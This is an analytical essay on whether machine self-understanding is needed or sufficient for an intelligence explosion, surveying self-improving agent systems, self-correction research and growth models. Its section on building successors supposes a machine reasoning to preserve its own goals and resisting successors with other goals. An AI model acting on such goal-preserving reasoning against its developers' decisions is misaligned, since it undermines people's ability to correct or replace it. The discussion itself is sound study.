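1. Such a machine has every kind of intellectual ability that people have.
2. By the time it exists, at least some people will be able to understand its design.
3. The machine will therefore be able to understand its design too.

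They accept that people differ in ability, and that a machine clever enough to run a household might be no use in an AI laboratory. They therefore have in mind a machine that can compete with the best human minds. On their account, the explosion starts when such a machine is put to work in a laboratory that designs machines like it. Until then, progress depends on how fast and how deeply people can think.

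Step 2 may be false because, as Bishop suggested, people might build the machine without understanding it. A machine that only matched its makers would then not understand itself either. But Good's argument requires only that the machine do its makers' work slightly better than they did.

Loosemore and Goertzel also think the quickest way for a machine to become more intelligent would probably be to move itself to faster hardware. This would take little self-understanding because, like the systems in Chalmers's example of ever-faster computers, the machine would need to know about chips rather than about its own mind. They would count a world of human-level minds thinking a thousand times faster as the result of an intelligence explosion.

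### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that sustained self-improvement requires a critical level of self-modelling, similar to von Neumann's critical size. Below it, a system that keeps modifying itself accumulates errors, and its performance levels off or declines. At or above it, each round of changes can bring a real gain. They call this level the introspection threshold, using "introspection" to mean a program's ability to simulate its own code.

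They describe a program that would meet the requirement. It has three main parts, each of which always finishes its work:

- The simulator, f_T, runs a given program for at most T steps and records what happens.
- The evaluator, V, judges the record.
- The modifier, M, uses the judgement to write a changed version of the program.

Together, these parts turn a program x into a new program, M(V(f_T(x))). Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that some program does this to its own code. For example, the program might simulate itself sorting a list, count the steps, and write a new version of itself that sorts by a different method. The new version can then do the same, and so on.

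Zhang and colleagues prove that such a program can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of rounds, a property they call completeness. Every version before the last can still examine and rewrite itself, even when the program replaces the code that does the rewriting. It first stores the new rewriting code in a spare area, then switches to running that code, and only then overwrites the old code, so it always has rewriting code that works.

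The completeness theorem shows that the machine can reach any program, but not that it would find a better one in a reasonable time or recognise it as better. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that writes one text after another into the spare area, shorter texts first, until it happens to write the desired program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the modifier must first write more than 10^300 shorter texts.

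Conversely, their necessity theorem starts with a program that can make any change to any part of its code while leaving the rest as it was. Such a program can also make no change and write itself out exactly, so it must be able to produce its whole code. Since it cannot store a full copy inside itself, it must, like a quine, contain a description of its working parts and machinery that expands the description.

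### From the theorem to the conjecture

The necessity theorem applies only to a program that is self-contained (nothing outside supplies it with its own code), can change every part of itself, and works out each change rather than altering itself at random. An intelligence explosion may not require any of these conditions.

Most programs are not self-contained in this sense. The computer they run on stores their code in a file, and a program with permission to read that file does not need to contain a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues say that a system which gets its code from outside still depends on external support. But that support may be just a hard disk, and if a machine could read its own files without human help, having to do so would not slow its improvement.

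A machine also does not need to be able to change every part of itself. If it could rewrite 90 per cent of its code but never the rest, it might still improve enormously. It could also write a better program from scratch instead of modifying itself.

Random changes are a harder case for the conjecture. Zhang and colleagues place random changes below the threshold, where they expect machines to degenerate. Yet they accept that von Neumann's machines could become more sophisticated through random changes to their blueprints, and those machines do not use their blueprints to work out which changes to make.

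Even a program that meets all the theorem's conditions needs only to contain its own code, which a quine does without understanding anything. The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim that an intelligence explosion requires a mind to know its own design.

Zhang and colleagues offer the threshold as a conjecture, supported partly by evidence about language models. They find that current models have a partial picture of their own abilities, are weak at predicting their own behaviour, detect their own mistakes unreliably and make only shallow changes to themselves in response. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes one of the more ambitious systems, Gödel Agent, which rewrites its own code as it runs. Zhang and colleagues consider even this self-modification partial, because Gödel Agent changes the code around its language model but not the model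 itself. Because of these shortcomings, they credit current models only with "quasi-introspection".

Most attempts to have models improve themselves soon stop producing gains. A poor self-model could explain this, but so could the lack of a reliable way to tell whether a change has helped. One way to separate these explanations is to give a system with a poor self-model reliable tests of its changes and see whether it keeps improving.

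### Improvement without understanding

Chalmers noted that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, but very slowly. This shows that minds can improve without anyone understanding them, but not that they can improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion.

To train a language model, engineers start with random weights and give the model text to predict. A program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The engineers understand this procedure, but they usually cannot explain how the finished model arrives at a particular answer. Even so, they have produced one generation of more capable models after another. A machine that could do the engineers' work could train its successor in the same way.

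Loosemore and Goertzel could reply that someone who knows how to train a mind understands its design, but this is true only in a weak sense. A racehorse breeder can very reliably produce faster horses without knowing how muscles contract or what to change inside a particular horse to make it faster. If their prerequisite is only the breeder's kind of knowledge, it is much easier to meet than the words "understand its own design" suggest.

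Copying a brain might also avoid the need for a theory of how it works. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that the singularity was not near because people would first have to understand the human brain in all its complexity. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Cannon agreed with Allen that a scan would need to capture how the brain works over time as well as its state at one moment, but saw no reason why scanners could not improve enough to do so.

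He cited functional magnetic resonance imaging as a sign of progress, but a single point in such a scan usually covers many thousands of neurons. Anyone copying a brain would also have to know which features of a neuron matter. If they left out synapse strengths, for example, the copy would probably not think at all. Copying a brain therefore takes some knowledge of how brains work, though far less than designing one. A perfect copy would be no more intelligent than the original, so an explosion would require something more, such as faster computers or thousands of copies doing AI research.

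A machine can build a successor with a design unlike its own. The engineers who wrote Deep Blue did not need to know how a human brain chooses a chess move. Similarly, a machine made of billions of hard-to-interpret weights might write a successor that was easier to understand. It would need to understand the successor, or at least know how to produce it, but it would not need to understand itself.

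### From proofs to tests

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program, the Gödel machine, that changes itself only after proving that the change is worth making. One part of the program works on its current problem while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial state, its environment and the rewards it can earn. The machine makes a change when it has proved that

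expected reward if it switches now > expected reward if it does not switch now.

*Goedel Machines* shows that every such change is "globally optimal", within the limits of what the machine can prove. The machine makes a change only after proving that it would do better, on average, by switching now than by continuing to search. This comparison already includes the chance of finding a better change later, because a machine that does not switch goes on searching.

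The Gödel machine can rewrite almost any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. Zhang and colleagues show that their program amounts to a Gödel machine if its evaluator checks such proofs and its modifier searches for them. They also point out that the optimality result assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove because of Gödel's theorem.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who are not the team that proposed the introspection threshold, argue that such proofs are impossible to find in practice. For example, a programming assistant might consider giving itself a tool for running tests. The tool could help the language model or confuse it, depending on the model's training. No one can write down axioms that would settle the question, but trying the tool might settle it.

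They therefore replaced proofs with tests. Their system starts with a coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few working offspring.
2. That agent studies records of its attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
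4. The new agent attempts some programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents was useful. The best agent on one set of tasks descended from two that had scored lower than their parents. The features that the agents added included a way to view only some lines of a file and a routine that made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best.

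The tasks came from SWE-bench, where they often involve several files in a Python project, and Polyglot, where most involve writing one file in any of several programming languages. Over 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks that the best agent could solve rose from 20 to 50 per cent. When the original agent made all the changes, the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the later agents had become better at improving agents as well as at other programming.

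The Huxley-Gödel Machine, on which Schmidhuber also worked, builds on this system. It addresses what *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as a mismatch between how well an agent scores and how much it can improve. An agent that does well on tests may produce descendants that do poorly, so the machine rates an agent's promise by the scores of all its descendants.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the agents more information about their failures. An agent in their system can compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt at one task with another agent's attempt at the same task. They ran their system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine from the same starting agent.

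In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents diagnose themselves using a procedure that people wrote and the agents cannot change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents rewrite this procedure too. The table gives the results of all four systems on programming tasks.

| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
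| Hyperagents | Polyglot, all tasks | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |

On Polyglot, the hyperagents had the same language-model settings and number of rounds as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and they improved by a similar amount. The other two systems used a different language model, so their scores are directly comparable only with each other. On SWE-bench, the Mendel Gödel Machine leads the Huxley-Gödel Machine by only three tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for few repeat runs. The lead on Polyglot is more convincing. Removing the comparison between an agent's own attempts lowered the Polyglot score from 93.2 to 79.7 per cent,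 while removing the comparison with other agents instead lowered it to 74.6 per cent. Agents therefore seem to have learned at least as much about their faults from comparison with other agents as from comparing their own attempts.

The hyperagents also worked on tasks other than programming. Their score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 0.71, partly because the first agent had not given its answers in the required format. Their score for designing rewards to train a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. When the procedure for making improvements was fixed, the scores reached only 0 and 0.21. When agents could change the procedure, they added a lasting memory and a way to track their performance, and so began keeping records of their own abilities. Jenny Zhang and colleagues caution that their results do not yet establish improvement that speeds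 itself up.

All four systems improved without the complete access to themselves that the introspection threshold would require. An agent can read the code for its own tools, as a programmer could, but most of its reasoning happens in the language model, which the agents neither understand nor change. These results are a problem for the idea that improvement needs a thorough self-model. But a fixed language model limits how far an agent can improve, so we can conclude less from them about an explosion. Zhang and colleagues add that the Darwin Gödel Machine still relies on tests that people wrote.

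### Self-correction without outside feedback

Researchers have also studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a language model reviews and revises its own answer without tests or any other new information from outside. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) notes that some previously reported gains depended on information about the correct answers. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models revised their answers repeatedly, performance settled at a stable level.

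A little algebra shows why this might happen. Let a be the share of a model's answers that are right. Suppose that each review fixes a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share d of the right ones. After one review, the share of right answers is

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c.

If a model starts with 70 per cent of its answers right, and each review fixes 20 per cent of its wrong answers (c) and spoils 10 per cent of its right ones (d), the first review leaves it with 69 per cent right. Further reviews bring it towards c/(c + d), which is about 67 per cent. A model that started at 50 per cent would rise towards the same level but not past it.

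If the model instead has a reliable test of which answers are right, it can leave those alone, so d is zero. Each round then removes a fifth of the remaining errors, and after ten rounds the share of wrong answers falls from 30 per cent to about 3 per cent. Real models would do worse, because the remaining errors are likely to be the hardest to fix.

Li (2026) found some evidence in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that more accurate models make errors that are harder to correct. Li gave 500 mathematics problems to each of three models. GPT-3.5 solved 66 per cent of them and corrected 26.8 per cent of its errors without help. A DeepSeek model solved 94 per cent but corrected only 16.7 per cent of its errors. However, the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors, so it must have corrected about five. Three more corrections would have raised its correction rate to that of GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5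 is also an old model, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Researchers disagree about which part of self-correction goes wrong. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) reviews evidence that models are worse at finding their mistakes than at fixing them. But Li found that all three models did worse when given hints about where their mistakes were, which suggests that finding mistakes is not the whole problem. Asking a model to explain its mistake may not help much either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six leading models, found that a model's explanation of its error could be inconsistent with its accuracy and confidence on the same question in other sessions.

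Self-correction sometimes works. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that large models corrected themselves better when they first restated the task in abstract terms, perhaps because the restatement gave them a clearer standard for judging their answers.

These results suggest that self-improvement often stalls because models cannot tell their good answers from their bad ones. They lack knowledge of their abilities, which a test can provide even to a model with no knowledge of its own design. The test doesn't always require people to judge each answer. Jenny Zhang and colleagues mention programs that became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against themselves. The rules determined who won, so the programs always had reliable feedback, although people had designed their learning method.

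### Which kind of self-knowledge each route uses

Evolution needs no self-knowledge, because the environment determines which organisms survive. Training a successor model requires knowledge of both models' abilities, to tell whether the new one is better. It also requires knowledge of how to train models, which people and machines can have without being able to explain the models they produce. Copying a brain requires a detailed description of it, but a scanner can produce the description, and the brain's owner need not understand it.

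The Gödel machine comes closest to using a complete self-description, because its axioms include an exact account of its code, hardware and initial state. But it only has to prove that one choice is better than another, not predict everything it will do. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the systems based on it use records of their successes and failures, and knowledge of part of their design.

None of these routes depends on introspection, because an outsider with the same code and test results could make the same changes. A machine needs full self-understanding only to deliberately redesign the parts of itself that do its thinking, rather than change them by trial and error.

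But an explosion has to be fast, and trial and error can be slow. Liu and colleagues use a simple model to show how a better diagnosis saves time. Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on ten parts of its code, one of which is faulty. If it checks them in random order, it must check five or six on average. If the same fault also makes it fail a second task, and the two tasks share only three parts, the fault must be in one of those three, and the agent must check only two on average.

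Self-understanding matters more when each test takes longer. At an hour per test, a thousand tests in a row would take about six weeks. If each test meant training a new model for three months, they would take 250 years. A machine that understood its own design well enough to need only ten of these tests could finish in two and a half years. Running many tests at once would also save time, but it would require many more computers.

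## Whether self-understanding would be enough for an intelligence explosion

Understanding a design does not guarantee being able to improve it. A schoolchild can understand how a program plays noughts and crosses, but if the program already plays perfectly, she cannot make it play better. A machine that understood its own design might be in the same position, or it might find a few improvements and then run out. Whether its intelligence exploded would depend on how many improvements remained, how much each one helped with the next, how long each took, and whether the machine made them.

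### An argument that leaves out self-understanding

Chalmers gives one of the most careful arguments for an intelligence explosion, and self-understanding is not among its premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues as follows:

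1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to build them.

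His case for the second premise relies on what he calls extendible methods. A method of producing intelligence is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't produce a genius by reproducing more skilfully. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning procedure and run it for longer.

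The value of self-understanding therefore depends partly on how the machine was made. A copied brain that understood itself could look for useful changes to its connections, though the copying method would provide no obvious way to improve it further. A machine produced by machine learning could improve the learning procedure without knowing how its own mind worked.

The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 49th machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as people. Chalmers only needs the thesis to hold for one kind of machine, for enough generations.

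Chalmers admits that the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on how we measure intelligence. If three machines score 10, 100 and 1,000 on one scale, they score 1, 2 and 3 on a logarithmic version of it, and the growth no longer looks explosive. He therefore wants a scale that matches what people ordinarily mean when they call one mind far more intelligent than another.

He also lists the ways in which an explosion could fail to happen. Self-understanding would help with only some of them.

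| Obstacle | What would go wrong | Would self-understanding help? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in intelligence space | Nothing much more intelligent than people is possible | No |
| Failure of takeoff | People cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves | Perhaps, if a machine of human ability noticed improvements that people had missed |
| Diminishing returns | Each improvement leads to a smaller one | Partly, by making improvements easier to find |
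| Correlation obstacles | Machines get much better at design but not at other things people care about | Very little |
| Situational defeaters | A disaster or a shortage of resources stops the work | Very little |
| Motivational defeaters | People or machines do not want to build more intelligent machines, or prevent others from doing so | It could make a machine more willing or less willing |

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. He considers diminishing returns the most serious of the first three obstacles, and he thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to prevent an explosion.

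### How much each improvement helps with the next

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the proportionality thesis as a question about investment. A machine can use some of its thinking to make itself better at thinking. If it gets back more than it used, it can reinvest the gain and get back still more. He calls what it gets back the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

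He illustrates the idea with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile of uranium led on average to k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

Yudkowsky describes three cases for machine intelligence:

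- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Suppose that a machine's gain is the logarithm of the work it invests. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work gain it 3 units. If it adds those to its investment, it gains about 3.001, so reinvesting hardly helps.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. Machines gradually take over more of the world's research, and the economy grows faster, but no single machine races ahead.
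- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the machine can reinvest its gains quickly, for example by rewriting its software.

For the third case, he argues that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although he calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He adds that people have never been able to spend the profits of their inventions on enlarging their brains or speeding up their neurons, as a machine could. But improving brains may have been easier or harder for evolution than it would be for an engineer, so evolution's pace is weak evidence about machines.

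Fermi's pile also shows why delays matter. About 0.6 per cent of its neutrons appeared late. Without them k would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until they appeared. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky does not offer the pile as evidence about minds, and he stresses that nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood uranium. Fermi's knowledge let him predict when the reaction would sustain itself and shut it down after 28 minutes. But the uranium would have reacted the same way if someone had kept piling it up out of curiosity. If machines are similar, understanding might matter more for controlling an explosion than for starting one.

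### What rising complexity would do to growth

A simple equation shows how returns to intelligence affect growth:

dI/dt = c · I^r

Here I is intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it rises, c sets the initial speed, and r represents the returns to intelligence. If r is 1, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as intelligence rises. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and in this equation intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time.

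For example, if I starts at 1, c is 0.5 a year and r is 1.5, the equation implies that 1/√I falls by 0.25 every year. It starts at 1, so it reaches zero after four years, and I becomes infinite.

Now suppose that each gain in intelligence also makes the machine harder to understand, which slows its search for the next gain. If the difficulty rises as I^0.7, we divide the rate of growth by I^0.7, and the exponent falls from 1.5 to 0.8. Intelligence is then only about 5.4 after four years. The table shows the results if the difficulty rises at other rates. All the numbers are invented to illustrate the equation and are not forecasts.

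| Difficulty rises as | Remaining exponent | I after 1 year | I after 4 years | I after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rise | 1.5 | 1.8 | infinite | already infinite |
| I^0.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 12.9 | infinite |
| I^0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 148 |
| I^0.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 32 |

In this model, how much the extra complexity slows the mind down matters more than whether the mind can ever fully understand itself, which is what people usually dispute. If the difficulty rises as I^0.3, complexity delays the explosion from year 4 to year 10 but doesn't prevent it. Someone who thinks complexity would prevent an explosion has to show that the difficulty rises at least as fast as I^0.5, or that r was lower to begin with.

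The model also shows why self-understanding is not enough. Suppose a machine always understands itself perfectly, so that complexity never slows it down, but r is only 0.8. Its intelligence again reaches about 5.4 after four years, because it gains too little from each improvement.

Complexity might instead stop growth altogether, which this equation cannot represent. Even with an exponent of 0.8, intelligence reaches about 1,000 after 30 years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) considers equations with a second term that starts small and eventually cancels the growth. He suggests that this term could represent a system straining under its own size or complexity. Its intelligence might then level off far below any theoretical limit. However, a machine that could no longer understand itself might still make some progress by trial and error.

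### How long each round of improvement takes

In the equation, a machine benefits from every improvement immediately. In practice, it must first design a change, test it and perhaps train a new version. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it greatly affects how growth can proceed.

If the machine in the first example can use its gains only once a year, its intelligence is about 8.8 after four years, whereas under the equation it was infinite by then. Its intelligence still grows explosively, reaching about 4,100 after eight years. But it can never become infinite in a finite time, because the machine completes a finite number of rounds and gains a finite amount in each.

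For intelligence to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds would have to shorten quickly enough. Halving their length each time would be enough, as in Chalmers's example of ever-faster computers. But if the rounds took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit, so the machine would never finish infinitely many. Ord proves that the size of the gains hardly matters. If the rounds shorten fast enough, intelligence becomes infinite even when every gain is the same size, but enormous gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

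Ord thinks that, in practice, rounds of self-improvement will stop getting shorter at some point. Replacing the machines that print computer chips can take decades, and improving how a model learns from text takes months. A program can rewrite the code around a language model in seconds, but he expects the gains from such changes to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

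Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up at first, as AI systems take over more of the research and the rounds become shorter. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth would continue at a high but steady rate, then level off as improvements run out.

Self-understanding could shorten each round of self-improvement. Suppose it takes nine months of experiments to choose a new design and three months to train it. A machine that understood its own design perfectly might skip the experiments and finish in three months, four times as fast. To go faster, it would need quicker training or more computers.

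*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another model that also includes delay, along with how much improvements in AI speed up research and how much harder progress becomes at the frontier. It models improvement in the whole system that develops AI, rather than in one machine working alone.

An intelligence explosion could move too fast for people to keep up even if its growth stayed finite. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and had no other effect, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

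### When ideas become harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that intelligence could keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines were far beyond people. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. The number of new US-approved drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of computer chip research fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving only because companies devoted vastly more money and labour to them.

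If machines replaced the researchers, the easy ideas would still already have been found. Thorstad concedes that machines would be better at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, and that the need to do this is part of why research gets harder over time. But he thinks the main difficulty comes from the subject and would remain whoever did the research.

An explosion could still happen if the number of researchers grew fast enough. Ord explains this with a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology A improves at the rate

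δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β).

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0, because ideas get harder to find.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. If the number of researchers stays the same, A has an exponent of 0.5, and percentage growth slows down. If AI systems instead do all the research on a fixed number of computers, and A measures how efficiently those systems run, then doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. L therefore rises in proportion to A, the exponent becomes 1 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, and percentage growth speeds up even though each idea is harder to find than the last.

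If β were 0.9, the exponent would be 0.9 and growth would slow. Thorstad is therefore right that diminishing returns could prevent an explosion, but they would have to diminish faster than the supply of AI researchers can make up for.

Ord notes that this model describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because it adds researchers without making any of them more intelligent. They don't need to understand their own minds, only to do research as well as people do and find ways to run AI systems on less computing power.

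Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If engineers can't speed up a step that takes one-tenth of a program's running time, the program can never run more than ten times as fast. Yudkowsky would expect a machine to look for ways around such obstacles. A machine that understood its own design would find its bottlenecks sooner, but it might still have to wait years for a new chip factory.

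Thorstad also objects that huge increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, have gained roughly the same number of Elo points (the usual rating of chess strength) each time their computing power has multiplied by a given factor. But Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. A program that gains 400 points every few years multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten each time, so we could equally say its strength grows exponentially. We can't infer from either description how fast machines would improve at designing machines, which is the ability that matters for an explosion.

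Chalmers offers little direct evidence about that ability. His example is Alan Turing, who he thinks was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet helped create the computer while most people created nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that one example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns will stay high. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence does not guarantee greater design ability.

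Growth that has accelerated for a long time can still slow down. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that predicted the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. In 2019, the United Nations instead projected that it would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad argues against an ambitious claim, but some defenders make a more modest one. *rebooting the singularity*, a response to recent philosophical critics, defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI can contribute to AI research. Thorstad's arguments that growth must eventually slow down are weaker against this version, since progress could be rapid for years before slowing.

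### Knowledge and resources from outside

A machine that understood its own design would still depend on much outside that design. François Chollet, who created the AI software library Keras, argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary of Chollet's essay, which describes the brain as one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture. Chollet thinks this environment, rather than the brain, currently limits human intelligence. If he is right, improving the brain alone would bring little gain.

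Chollet also denies that one human brain can design an intelligence greater than itself. He says that billions of people have lived and none has done it (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). But for most of history nobody had a computer, so most of them could not have made a serious attempt. By the same reasoning, someone in 1900 could have concluded that people could not build an aeroplane.

A machine could also start with everything people had written about AI, run many copies of itself and use existing laboratories. If Chollet is right that culture makes people intelligent, a machine that could read all of it would have a great advantage. But his argument suggests that progress would depend on how fast the machine's surroundings improved, including its computers and experiments.

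Chollet also denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds that no method of solving problems does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* replies that most of those problems belong to worlds that behave completely at random, and that a machine that was helpless in such a world could still outperform people in the real one.

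In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) makes a more precise argument about what a machine could gain by changing itself. He starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that the speed of improvement equals the effort put into it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects nearly cancel, and intelligence rises by about the same amount every year.

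Benthall then considers prediction, since a machine needs to predict the effects of its actions to pursue almost any goal. He identifies four ways to improve it:

- The machine can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions. But any good reason to change them would have to come from data, so it cannot improve them by thought alone.
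- It can collect better data, which requires it to interact with the world.

Self-understanding would help mostly with the first two. A machine that knew its design perfectly could remove every error and wasted step from its calculations. But it could not work out from its own code whether a new drug would cure a disease, because that depends on facts about people's bodies.

But machines may be far from that limit. A program that can become 100,000 times faster before it reaches the limit of its hardware could still undergo an intelligence explosion. For some subjects, a machine can also produce its own data, as some chess and Go programs do when they learn by playing against themselves. Benthall accepts that his argument is not decisive, because nobody knows how hard it would be for a machine to get more hardware and data.

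### Whether a machine would build its successor

A machine might be able to build a more intelligent successor but choose not to. Chalmers suggests that people might design machines to be unwilling to build successors, or that the machines might realise that building them was against their interests.

Suppose a machine's goal is to cure diseases, and it expects to cure 20 by itself. A more intelligent successor with the same goal would cure 100, but a successor with a different goal would cure none and would stop the first machine from curing any. The first machine does better by building the successor only if it thinks the successor has more than a 20 per cent chance of sharing its goal. If the successor could cure only 25 diseases, the chance would have to be above 80 per cent.

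Understanding its own design could make the machine more confident that its successor would share its goal. If it knew which parts gave it that goal, it could try to build the same parts into the successor. Because of Löb's theorem, it could not prove in general that a successor at least as strong in logic would reason correctly, but it might not need to be certain. Studying its design closely might also make it more cautious, if it discovered how easily small changes affected its goals.

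Self-understanding could also let a machine improve itself without building a separate one. But a large change to its own mind could alter its goals too, so it would face much the same choice.

Chalmers considers the reply that an intelligence explosion would take only one machine that greatly valued building more intelligent ones, even if other machines were unwilling to build them. He thinks this might be right if that machine came first, but other machines might be able to stop it if it came later.

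This objection also assumes that the machine gets to decide whether its successor is built. A company that owned the machine could have its engineers train the next model regardless of what the machine preferred. The machine's reluctance would matter most if people could no longer build its successor without its help.

### AI systems doing AI research

Researchers can now look for early signs of such a feedback loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems already speed up AI research enough to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers.

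In their model, better training methods produce more capable models, and more capable models help to find better training methods. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

- how much extra research effort improves training methods, after allowing for ideas becoming harder or easier to find
- how much more capable models add to research effort
- how much better training methods raise the models' capabilities

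They measure each as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. If the product is above 1, each gain leads to a proportionately larger one, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding resources.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. AI engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, which is about 60 per cent of what the loop needs.

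They call this a rough calculation and stress how uncertain the data are. They also think the loop is getting stronger, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Ord also cautions that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens outside that range. In the table of invented growth rates above, all four machines scored between 1.6 and 1.8 after a year, although only two of them were heading for infinity.

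Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how much AI helps. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that its own survey gave a figure of about 4. Favaro and Clark, also of Anthropic, found that the number of lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

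An eightfold rise in code speeds up research by less than eightfold. Suppose that writing code takes 30 per cent of the time in a research project and the rest goes on waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If engineers write code eight times as fast, the project takes about 74 per cent as long as before, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast. The extra code may also be less useful. Cunningham and colleagues think all these figures are clearly rising, but they find the size of the figures hard to interpret.

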